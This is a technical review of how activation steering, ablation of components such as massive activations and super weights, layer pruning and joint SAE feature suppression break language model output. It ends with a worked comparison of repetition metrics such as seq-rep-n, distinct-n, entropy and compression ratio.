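When the scores are fixed, sampling draws each token independently from the same short list, so the output is a random mix of a few words, which often belong to the target concept. If five words each have a probability of 0.2, one word in five will on average repeat the word before it, but the probability that a four-word phrase is immediately followed by an exact copy of itself is only 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

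Neither decoding method produces a phrase loop in this limit. To repeat "soft breeze blows across the deck", a model must write "breeze" after "soft" and "blows" after "breeze", so its scores must depend on what it has just written. Phrase loops at moderate strengths therefore need a mechanism that uses the preceding text, and the obvious candidates are induction heads and the self-reinforcement they can support. This is an inference, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not count loops or examine these heads.

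The three-token example shows how steering and copying could together cause repetition. At α = 2, each of the three words has a probability of 0.33. Suppose copying adds 1 to the score of "ecstatic" each time it appears. Its probability is then 0.58 after one appearance, 0.79 after two and 0.91 after three. The chance that the first three words are all "ecstatic" is 15%, compared with 4% from steering alone. With the same copying but no steering, it is about 0.007%, because the model hardly ever writes the word. Copying could make a phrase repeat in the same way, by raising the score of each word in the phrase once the word before it has appeared.

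If this is right, phrase loops should appear at lower strengths than single-word loops under greedy decoding. In the energy-bills summaries steered away from toxicity, the model first recycled whole phrases, then wrote mostly "and" when steered more strongly. This fits the predicted order, but it is only one example. Either way, a phrase loop is good evidence that a setting has not reached the limit, because the model must still be responding to its own text.

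### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and two smaller versions of Qwen 3. They steered these models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. To build each vector, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts that expressed the concept. They compared these with 500 texts that either expressed the opposite or came from the model under test, given an empty prompt.

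Of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, most had probabilities that peaked at a smaller α and then fell, and a few had probabilities that rose all the way from α = 0, as the theory predicts. Choosing the most likely tokens at α = 200 should favour those that keep rising, so it is impressive that most of them still peaked earlier.

With steering in a middle or late layer, the dominant tokens usually matched the concept. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "clinical". At large negative strengths, the dominant tokens were unrelated to the concept.

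The theory was less successful at predicting *which* tokens would dominate. They were the ones with extreme log-odds when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered the middle layers, where most people apply steering vectors. In early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. The researchers note that early-layer steering is known to work less well. The large-strength limit suggests a more specific reason, which is that the unembedding matrix is applied to v as if v were a final-layer vector, but a direction that represents joy in an early layer may not represent joy in the last one.

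The results for cross-entropy were clearer. On a million tokens of web text, every model's curve was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. This plateau is the best evidence that normalisation matters, because the simple model doesn't have one. In the simple model, the slope of the cross-entropy approaches a positive constant, so the cross-entropy keeps rising, from 3.4 at α = 4 to 7.0 at α = 6 in the three-token example. In a real model, it levels off because the predictions no longer depend on the prompt, so the plateau is not a reassuring sign. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

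The results are weakest for how often the target concept appears in the output. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The researchers describe the predicted S-shape as "more often true than false". It was cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2 than in the other models.

Some of the exceptions arose because, for certain layers and concepts, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths. The output then degenerated without mentioning the concept. This can't happen in the simple model, where the target concept only gains probability. In a transformer, the token a direction favours may not be a word for the concept, or even a word.

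Other exceptions came from errors in the judge's scoring. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Much of this rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count. The original instructions also told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so an incoherent string of violent adjectives would have counted as a success.

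The tests support the theory's account of the curves' shapes. The shapes also stayed the same when the researchers built vectors from only ten pairs of texts or steered only the last token. But the theory can't predict the value of α at which a particular model will break. A strength of 200 has no general meaning either, since the researchers went up to 2,000 when they normalised the vectors first. They still have to search for a usable strength, and the theory mainly helps them decide where to stop.

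### The off-manifold account

A different explanation is common in the steering literature. Ordinary text produces activations that fill only a small part of the space of possible activations. Researchers often call this part a manifold. Later layers have learned to process only activations from this part. A large addition can push the stream outside it, where there is no reason to expect those layers to work properly.

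Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, presents the off-manifold account as a hypothesis, alongside the possibility that a steering direction is entangled with other features. As an example of entanglement, the thesis cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Both risks grow with steering strength. Entanglement is a natural explanation for fluent text with unwanted side effects, whereas the off-manifold account is meant to explain incoherence.

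There is some indirect evidence that steering stops having a regular effect beyond a certain range. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of particular personas, such as a psychopathic one. The log-odds of the persona's answer shifted in proportion to the steering strength. This agrees with the simple model above, in which the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α.

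Bigelow and colleagues restricted the analysis to strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others, because beyond those limits the answers stopped changing steadily in one direction. They suggest that larger strengths push the activations into a region where their account no longer applies. The correlation between their predictions and the model's behaviour at held-out strengths averaged 0.98, but all of those strengths lie inside the range where the account was already known to work.

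Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the off-manifold idea into a formula. They define a "validity" between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the rest of the model can process a steered activation, and they assume that it falls as the activation moves away from the manifold. With α for the strength, it has the form

D(α) = (1 + (α − c)² / L)^(−k)

Here c is the strength at which the activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and k sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of c, L and k. For instance, if c = 0, L = 100 and k = 1, validity is 0.8 at α = 5, 0.5 at α = 10 and 0.1 at α = 30.

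They then use this factor to explain two measurements. "Preference" is how strongly the model favours an answer that shows the target concept over one that shows the opposite, and "utility" is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task. Both are in log-odds:

preference = (sα + β) · D(α) + b

utility = β′ · D(α) + b′

The slope s depends on how well the steering direction lines up with the concept. Steering affects preference both directly and by reducing validity, but it affects utility only by reducing validity. With s = 1, β = 0 and b = 0 in the example, preference rises to 5 at α = 10 and falls to 3 at α = 30. Under this formula, the target behaviour itself can fade when steering is very strong, which cannot happen in the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

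Xu, Wu and colleagues fitted these curves to measurements from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested steering vectors and two ways of changing the weights, scaling each change by a multiplier. All three methods produced similar curves. Preference changed almost linearly when the multiplier was near zero, then flattened out. Utility was highest around zero and declined on both sides before it stabilised. The fitted curves had an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect match).

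### What the off-manifold account leaves open

A close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and many smooth curves with that many would also fit. Applying the fitted curves to new questions is a better test. For steering vectors, the utility curves still fit well, with an R² of at least 0.96 in all but one of 18 cases. The preference curves were less reliable, and one had an R² below zero, which is worse than predicting the average. Some of the curves for weight changes failed completely, with R² values as low as −12.

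The main gap is that Xu, Wu and colleagues never measured how far any activation was from the manifold. They inferred the loss of validity from the decline in preference and utility that it was supposed to explain. A manifold also isn't needed to explain why the scores flatten at large strengths, because normalisation alone would have that effect.

Their measure of utility is also only indirect evidence of broken text. Each question had two prewritten answers, one with the target concept and one with its opposite, and they defined utility as the probability that the model gives one or the other. They did not compute it from text the steered model wrote, so a low utility could mean a loop, a word salad or a sensible answer that matched neither prewritten one.

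In some settings, utility was slightly higher at a small positive or negative strength than at zero. Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the unsteered activations do not lie exactly on the manifold. That could be true, but because c is adjustable, their account can fit a peak at almost any strength. The finding is a reason to doubt that steering always does harm, although cross-entropy on general text and the probability of two particular answers are very different measures.

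A new training objective for steering vectors and weight changes, based on this analysis, rewards the model for keeping both answers probable. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering vectors trained with this objective scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method. The objective doesn't involve distance from a manifold, so this improvement is only weak evidence about whether the off-manifold account is correct.

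Ordinary distance is also a poor basis for validity. Doubling the whole residual stream moves it a long way without changing the normalized input to the next block, so validity would fall sharply for no good reason. The account would work better with a distance that depends only on direction. Even then, it would need to explain why changes of the same size do more damage in some directions than in others, a difference that also appears in experiments on removing components.

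The off-manifold account and the large-strength limit are compatible, and they may apply to different ranges of steering strength. The derivation of the limit requires only that R(α), the sum of what the later blocks write, stays bounded. At very large strengths, the content of R(α) doesn't matter because αv is much larger. At moderate strengths, where most steering experiments take place, R(α) can be as large as αv or larger, and what the later blocks write in response to an unusual input could determine whether the text remains coherent. Neither theory can yet predict what they will write.

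## What happens when components are removed, singly and together

Removing a component takes away only what that component writes, so the size of the perturbation is limited. The large-strength limit therefore can't explain why some removals ruin the generated text. Removing a whole layer often does little visible harm, but in some models removing a single weight reduces the output to gibberish.

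### Why removal can break text

Let o be what a component writes for one text and ō its average over many texts. The output then has a constant part and a varying part:

o = ō + (o − ō)

Later layers were trained with ō in their input, so removing it gives them an unfamiliar input, even if the component carried no information about the text.

Removing a component can also change the scale of the next block's input, because normalisation shrinks everything else when one component writes a very long vector. Suppose that vector has length 100 and the rest of the stream, at right angles to it, has length 10. Without the component, the rest of the stream is about ten times its usual size after normalisation.

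Some components may also suppress a continuation that would otherwise be likely. The heads that Mahaut and Franzon found counteracting prompted loops might do this. If such a head lowers the score of a looping token by 2 and the loop continues with probability 0.5, removing the head raises that probability to 0.88. Removing components can also reduce looping, as Hiraoka and Inui found when they switched off repetition neurons.

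Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation only the varying one, while partial scaling shrinks both in the same proportion:

(1 + α)o = (1 + α)ō + (1 + α)(o − ō), with −1 < α < 0

Mean ablation avoids most of the damage from a missing constant or a change of scale. But if a head counteracts repetition only after a loop has begun, mean ablation still removes that response, because it replaces the head's varying output with a constant. It can also insert an output that the component never produces. For example, if a head writes v for half of all texts and −v for the other half, its mean output is zero, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

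Partial scaling shows how the damage grows, often unevenly, as a component is reduced. In the example with lengths 100 and 10, halving the component only doubles the size of everything else in the next block's input, while removing 90% of it multiplies that size by seven, so a sweep that stopped at half strength would miss most of the effect.

### Massive activations

The best evidence on zero ablation compared with mean ablation comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers several models, including LLaMA2-7B (2023). For any given text, up to four entries in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream are enormous, with the largest around 2,500 and the median entry about 0.2. The enormous entries appear in the same two dimensions for every text, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary.

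Setting the entries to zero in the layer where they first appear, then running the later layers as normal, raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better) from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text and reduced average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them instead to their averages over 100 texts left both figures practically the same. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the entries raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, and using the averages again left it unchanged.

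The entries therefore carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on their presence. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm, but this control doesn't match the size of the change, since changing an entry from 0.2 to zero is a far smaller perturbation than changing one from 2,500 to zero.

Attention probably explains much of the damage. In later layers, most of the attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, and Sun and colleagues found that this adds a roughly constant term to the attention output. Without the massive activations, that attention would go to other tokens, and many heads would produce different outputs at every position. An average used to replace the massive activations must also be computed separately for each position, because averaging over all positions in a text of 4,096 tokens would replace a value of 2,500 at one or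 two tokens with a value of about 1 everywhere.

The damage varies by model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the zeroing on more models and found severe damage in LLaMA-2-7B, moderate damage in Falcon-7B and apparently none in Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged.

Newer work suggests that massive activations are useful but not ideal. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters developed them even inside a separate, protected channel that the researchers added for the model's answer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results on several tasks after making the affected tokens less uniform from layer to layer, without removing them.

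Sun and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy but not repetition, so we can't tell from their results whether the broken models loop or write word salad.

### Super weights

A massive activation can depend on a single weight, which Yu and colleagues (2024) call a "super weight" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. It sits in the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream. Apple's *The “Super Weight”*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that Llama-7B generates "complete gibberish" without its super weight. That description sounds more like word salad than a loop.

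In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published. ARC-Easy is a science test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
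| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. The test only requires the model to rank a few fixed answers, so a decent score doesn't mean that it can still write.

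Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and found no measurable effect. They conclude that removing super weights does not damage every model. This conclusion is hard to accept because they changed both the models and the method of choosing weights. Yu and colleagues choose weights that cause activation spikes, and these need not be the largest. Removing weights chosen that way made Llama-3-8B collapse, while zeroing the largest weights left the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unharmed, so the method could easily explain the difference. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

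Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that masking 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability. They ranked the neurons and masked them one after another until perplexity surged. This kind of search shows that such small sets exist, but it gives little evidence about the effect of masking a typical set of ten neurons.

None of this work counted repetition. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* comes closest to linking it to the removal of components. The paper studied models whose MLP blocks are divided into many "experts", with each token using only a few. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output "repetitive and uninformative", but the paper did not measure how often the removal caused repetition.

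### Removing layers, heads and neurons

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that models still did nearly as well on question-answering tests after losing a substantial fraction of their deepest layers. The models' predictions of ordinary web text got steadily worse as more layers were removed, so the question-answering scores again did not reflect all of the damage. The last layer is an exception and should stay. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) likewise found that deeper layers in Llama 2 change the residual stream less than earlier ones, except for the last, which changes it most.

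*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B noticeably changed the prediction at the current position but barely changed predictions at later positions. These deeper layers seem mainly to refine the choice of the next token. However, the experiment used fixed text. When a model writes its own text, even one different token could lead it into a loop.

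*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in Llama models after removing either whole layers or parts of layers, such as heads and MLP neurons, and then fine-tuning the smaller models to recover lost knowledge. The models continued Wikipedia passages, and a text counted as repetitive if a recurring sequence covered a large share of it. With top-p sampling, 5.9% of the intact model's texts were repetitive, compared with 12.4% after removing parts of layers and 15.4% after removing whole layers. With greedy decoding, the rates were 26.6%, 63.1% and 63.7%.

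Only the pruned models had the extra fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pruning. But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on instruction data with little repetition made it repeat itself less, so the fine-tuning probably didn't raise the repetition rates.

To explain the increase, Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Let a be the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and e the total probability of the tokens that leave it, counting only tokens that the sampling method can pick. The chance of staying in the loop for one more step is

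ρ = a / (a + e)

and the chance of a repetitive text is at most R · ρ_max^ℓ. Here R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ_max the highest value of ρ within it, and ℓ the number of consecutive steps needed for the text to count as repetitive. If ℓ is 20 and a + e is 1, lowering e from 0.10 to 0.05 triples ρ^ℓ, from 0.12 to 0.36.

Lee and colleagues suggest that an intact model often has several good continuations with similar probabilities, and that pruning leaves one of them dominant. Top-p sampling can make this worse, because if every alternative falls below the cut-off, a model that is repeating itself cannot leave the loop at that step.

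The evidence for this account is incomplete. In the intact model, changing just the first two tokens of a loop to other likely tokens reduced repetition from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, which shows that a few token choices can have a large effect. But the measurements of ρ compared different ways of fine-tuning a pruned model, so they did not show directly that pruning raises ρ.

### Suppressing three features at once

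Most of the experiments above remove one component or remove several in a fixed order. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked whether perturbing several components together does damage that perturbing each one alone does not. They suppressed SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct by adding a feature's direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a negative strength c, at every token, including those in the prompt.

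This method subtracts the same amount whether a feature is absent or strong, so it isn't ablation. Its results describe the effect of pushing the model away from features, and apply only loosely to removing them.

The three features were labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer (as in "I don't have feelings") and wonder. Three of the six prompts were introspective questions. The other three were control tasks unrelated to the features: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre. Each prompt had 12 completions per setting.

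At c = −500, about a third of the stream's average length, suppressing any one feature left the control tasks intact. Suppressing all three removed the content from the answers but often left their layout. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". A detector for invented codes like this flagged 7 of the 72 completions: four recipes, two sets of tyre instructions and one introspective answer. It flagged none of the engine explanations, which kept repeating "high-pressure, and high-pressure".

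Two features at a time gave an intermediate result. Most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation.

To test whether any three features would have the same effect, the researchers tried five other triples of features that were active on the control tasks but had no special link to introspection. Each triple moved the stream by nearly the same distance as the original. None of the 360 completions from these triples contained the placeholder pattern. The 95% confidence intervals for the pattern's frequency are 4.8% to 18.7% for the original triple and 0% to 1.1% for the others.

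Removing the other triples still damaged the output. Between 8% and 54% of the completions failed a basic test for word loops, long runs of one character and near-empty text, compared with 4.2% for the original triple. The original triple therefore stands out for the kind of damage its removal caused, not the amount.

The detector may also be slightly biased toward the original triple. One of its two rules matches "Vc." followed by a number, a pattern so specific that it presumably came from that triple's output. The detector would miss other filler, such as a list with "[item]" after every number.

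### The control for size

Three features at c = −500 are a much larger perturbation than one feature at c = −500. The length of the summed directions depends on the cosines between them, which are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110:

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) = 1.91

The joint suppression moves the stream by about 955. For a fairer comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the philosophy feature alone at c = −1000 and did the same with 50 random directions. In all three cases, the stream grew to 1.5 to 1.6 times its normal length, and its cosine with the unsteered stream was 0.64.

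The detector flagged the placeholder pattern in 6 of the 2,400 completions produced with random directions. The researchers read those six and found three ordinary phrases in brackets, two loops and one borderline case. On the recipe prompt alone, the detector flagged 4 of 12 completions under joint suppression and 2 of 400 with random directions. These results are good evidence that the size of a perturbation does not determine how the text fails.

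It is less clear that suppressing three features together has an effect that suppressing one feature of equal size does not. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone produced the pattern in 1 of 90 completions at c = −1000, and the confidence interval for that rate overlaps with the one for joint suppression.

The random directions also caused damage. They failed the basic test in 8.5% of completions, about twice the rate for joint suppression, and reduced vocabulary variety to 65% of normal, the same level as the philosophy feature did. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that the control compares patterns of damage and is not a neutral baseline. They are less careful in their abstract, where they describe random directions of the same size as not damaging unrelated tasks. On Qwen, that is true only for placeholder text.

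### Gemma and Llama

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated the tests on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with features specific to each model. The table compares perturbations of roughly equal size. The Qwen figures cover all six prompts, while the others cover only the control tasks.

| Model and perturbation | Failure counted | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
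| Qwen, suppression | Placeholder text | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Qwen, suppression | Basic test | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, amplification | Basic test | 58.3% | Not available | 1.7% |
| Llama, suppression | Basic test | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, amplification | Basic test | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

On Gemma, the effect appeared mainly when the researchers amplified the features. The soup recipe, for example, became "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". At c = 200, three features together broke 21 of 36 control completions (58%), while one feature broke none. But the three together move the stream by about 345, and the single feature broke 39% of control completions at c = 400, so the larger shift probably explains some of the gap.

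Llama is the most useful check because it is the only one of the three models whose SAE was trained on the same instruction-tuned model. Suppressing feature directions again did more harm than suppressing random ones. However, the difference between joint and single suppression did not hold after controlling for perturbation size. At c = −10, suppressing three features together broke 5 of 24 control completions, while suppressing one broke none of 30. When scaled up to match the joint perturbation, the single-feature perturbation broke 3 of 24 and shrank the vocabulary about as much as joint suppression did.

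Under amplification, the basic test flagged nothing in either condition, but joint steering did more damage: vocabulary variety fell to 42% of normal with three features, compared with 79% with one and 94% with random directions. The researchers had predicted that the effect would appear only under amplification and that the text would stay varied. They report that both predictions were partly wrong.

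### Size, direction and compensation

The direction of a perturbation clearly matters, since perturbations of the same size had very different effects in all three models. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction, so it may disturb many features slightly and few badly. Size also matters, because single features that were harmless at one strength did damage at about twice that strength.

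Compensation is harder to establish. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose that when they suppress one feature, the model draws on the other two for content, and that it runs out of substitutes when they suppress all three. A simple threshold in the size of the perturbation could produce much the same pattern. At c = −500, suppressing one feature moves the stream by 500, suppressing a pair moves it by between 700 and 790, and suppressing all three moves it by 955. The engine explanation stayed coherent when one feature was suppressed at this strength, but broke down under every pair, and under each single feature at c = −1000. A threshold between 500 and 700 would account for all of these results without compensation.

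The placeholder text is the best reason to think that size isn't the only factor, but this evidence comes from only seven completions. A more direct test would measure whether suppressing one feature makes the others more active or increases their influence on the output.

The effects of removing layers are ambiguous in the same way. In *PIP* (2025), a pruning study, removing 12.5% of the older OPT-1.3B model raised perplexity from 16.9 to 20.4, but removing 29.2% raised it to 98.9. The remaining layers may have compensated for the first removals but not for later ones. But perplexity would also rise faster and faster if the pruning method removed the least important layers first, even if no layer compensated for another.

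## Counting repetition in a text

Researchers count repetition in many ways, and the counts can disagree about the same text. A short invented loop is enough to show how the common measures work and where they part ways:

*the storm grew and the storm grew and the storm grew and*

### Repeated n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of N words contains N − n + 1 of them, because they overlap, so the twelve-word example has nine 4-grams. The first four are all different ("the storm grew and", "storm grew and the", "grew and the storm", "and the storm grew"), and the other five repeat them. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, turned this count into a score:

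seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of unique n-grams) / (number of n-grams)

The score is 0 when no n-gram repeats and approaches 1 as the text repeats more. For the example, seq-rep-4 is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. Li and colleagues used seq-rep-2, which is 1 − 4/11 = 0.64 here.

Welleck and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue 50-token passages for another 100 tokens. With greedy decoding, seq-rep-4 averaged 0.44, compared with 0.006 for human-written text. One continuation kept repeating the word "Portuguese" and scored 0.74. Another repeated "We're going to crash" and scored 0.79. A third, about a basketball player, announced much the same honour with a new date each time. This phrase recycling scored only 0.28, although a reader would reject it as quickly as the other two.

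Seq-rep-4 can fail to detect recycling. If the example had read "the storm grew and the wind grew and the sea grew and", all nine 4-grams would be different, so seq-rep-4 would be 0. Three of the eleven 2-grams would still be repeats, giving a seq-rep-2 of 0.27.

Distinct-n is the same count the other way up:

distinct-n = (number of unique n-grams) / (number of n-grams) = 1 − seq-rep-n

Distinct-n runs from just above 0 to 1, and higher means more varied. Distinct-2 for the storm loop is 4/11, or 0.36. Some researchers use the same name but a different denominator. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) divide the number of unique n-grams by the length of the text, which would give 4/12, or 0.33. The difference is trivial in a long text, but researchers should still report which version they used, and whether they scored each completion separately or pooled several.

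The type-token ratio, also called distinct-1, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It is 4/12, or 0.33, for the loop and 0.50 for the version with wind and sea. It is a good measure of narrow vocabulary, including text in which the same adjective appears with every noun. It ignores word order, so a loop and a random shuffle of the same words get the same score.

A common summary multiplies three of these scores together:

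diversity = (1 − seq-rep-2) × (1 − seq-rep-3) × (1 − seq-rep-4)

The storm loop scores 4/11 × 4/10 × 4/9 = 0.065, and the recycled version scores 8/11 × 9/10 × 1 = 0.65. The product again ranges from 0 to 1. It is convenient for a chart because it responds to both short and long repeats. But a reader can't tell from 0.65 which kind of repeat lowered the score, so it is better to give the three factors as well.

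None of these scores measures the quality of the writing. Word salad does well on all of them because it rarely repeats itself. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of steering GPT-2 towards positive text, and PPLM, an older method that alters the model's activations as it writes, had the highest distinct-2 (0.86). Its text was also by far the least predictable to a second language model, with a perplexity of 142 compared with 11 for plain GPT-2.

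### Repeats in the model's predictions

The measure called rep/ℓ looks at predictions rather than finished text:

rep/ℓ = share of positions where the most likely next token is among the previous ℓ tokens

Welleck and colleagues ran their model over human-written articles and checked whether each top prediction appeared in the preceding 128 words. It did 63% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human author wrote, so a healthy value is well above zero. A stricter measure, wrep/ℓ, counts a repeat only if the prediction was also wrong, and was 35%.

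Both versions range from 0 to 1. Computing either one requires access to the model unless the completions are greedy, because other saved completions don't record the model's top predictions. If the storm loop were a greedy completion with no prompt, eight of its twelve words would have occurred among the previous four, so rep/ℓ would be 0.67 for any ℓ of 4 or more. With ℓ = 3 it would be 0, because each word recurs only after four words.

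The rep/ℓ metric suits perturbation experiments because the model can be given the same human text at every setting. If the score on that text rises at higher α, the perturbed model leans towards repeating even when its context contains no loop. A seq-rep score can't show this, because it combines the tendency to start repeating with the later effects of copying.

### Entropy and compression

Counts of unique n-grams take no account of how often each one occurs. N-gram entropy does:

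H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of the text's n-grams that are g. The entropy H is 0 when every n-gram is the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of n-grams, when all are different. In the storm loop, three 2-grams occur three times each and one occurs twice, so H is 1.98 bits out of a possible 3.46.

The difference between type-token ratio and entropy matters for output like the energy-bills summary that was mostly "and". A 100-word text with 91 "and"s and nine other words used once each has a type-token ratio of 0.10, the same as a text in which ten words appear ten times each. The single-word entropy is 0.72 bits for the first text and 3.32 bits for the second.

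The compression ratio requires no choice of n:

compression ratio = (size of the text) / (size after compression)

A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with an instruction to copy it from further back. For the storm loop, it stores only the first 19 characters and one instruction to copy the next 37. This shrinks the text from 56 bytes to about 41, of which 18 are a fixed header and checksum, so the ratio of original to compressed size is about 1.4. A higher ratio means more repetition. The ratio has no fixed upper limit, and a very short text without repeats can have a ratio below 1 because of the header. The ratio is therefore of little use on single short completions and works better on long texts or on many texts joined together.

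### Rules for loops

A yes-or-no rule is easier to use than a score when the only question is whether a text is stuck. The simplest kind of rule checks for consecutive repeats, such as the same word six times in a row. This rule does not detect the storm loop, however long the loop runs, because no word in it ever directly follows itself.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used a rule that covers phrases. A text counts as stuck if it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. They applied it to the first 200 tokens of 5,000 passages from GPT-2 Large. The rule fired on 74% of passages with greedy decoding, 0.4% with top-p sampling at p = 0.95, and 0.3% of human texts. (The storm loop just qualifies.)

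The rule checks only the end of the text, so it can miss earlier loops. If the model writes a single new word after the third "and", the rule no longer detects the loop, although seq-rep-4 only drops from 0.56 to 0.50. If the model leaves one loop and enters another, whether the rule detects repetition depends on where the text stops. The rule also misses cycles longer than 66 tokens, because they can't fit three times into 200 tokens. Hiraoka and Inui's rule searches the whole text, so it can detect loops that end earlier, but it needs three evenly spaced copies of a ten-token sequence. It would first detect the storm loop at the eighteenth word.

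The table gives each measure for the twelve-word loop and for the same loop continued to 200 words.

| Measure | Range, from least to most repetitive | 12 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq-rep-4 | 0 to almost 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| rep/ℓ (greedy, ℓ of 4 or more) | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| distinct-2 | 1 to almost 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Type-token ratio | 1 to almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Diversity product, n = 2 to 4 | 1 to almost 0 | 0.065 | 0.000008 |
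| 2-gram entropy | maximum to 0 bits | 1.98 of 3.46 | 2.00 of 7.64 |
| Compression ratio (gzip) | below 1, no upper limit | about 1.4 | about 20 |
| One word six times in a row | no, yes | no | no |
| Phrase three times at the end | no, yes | yes | yes |

### The effect of length

Nothing about the loop changed between the two columns except how long it ran. For a text that consists entirely of a cycle of k different words, and is long enough to complete it,

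seq-rep-n = 1 − k / (N − n + 1)

so the score rises with N and falls with k. A 20-word sentence written twice scores 0.46 on seq-rep-4, and the same sentence written ten times scores 0.90. Two papers that report seq-rep-4 at different output lengths are reporting different quantities.

Length also distorts comparisons between settings. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable, seemed to loop less as the number of candidates grew. They attributed this largely to the texts getting shorter. Perturbations also often change output length. The type-token ratio is especially sensitive to length because words like "the" and "and" recur in any good text, so longer completions have lower ratios even when nothing is wrong.

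The usual remedy is to score the same number of words in every completion, as Welleck and colleagues did with continuations of 100 tokens. Shorter completions need a separate count. A three-word answer contains no 4-grams, so its seq-rep-4 is undefined, and a script shouldn't record it as 0.

A score for a whole text can also hide a loop that starts late. Suppose a model writes 100 words without repeating any 4-gram and then repeats "the storm grew and" for the next 100. Seq-rep-4 is 0.47 for the whole text but 0.91 for the last 50 words. One way to detect such loops is to slide a fixed-length window along the text and keep the highest score. Even in normal writing, the highest score will be above the average across windows, so the unperturbed completions have to be scored the same way.

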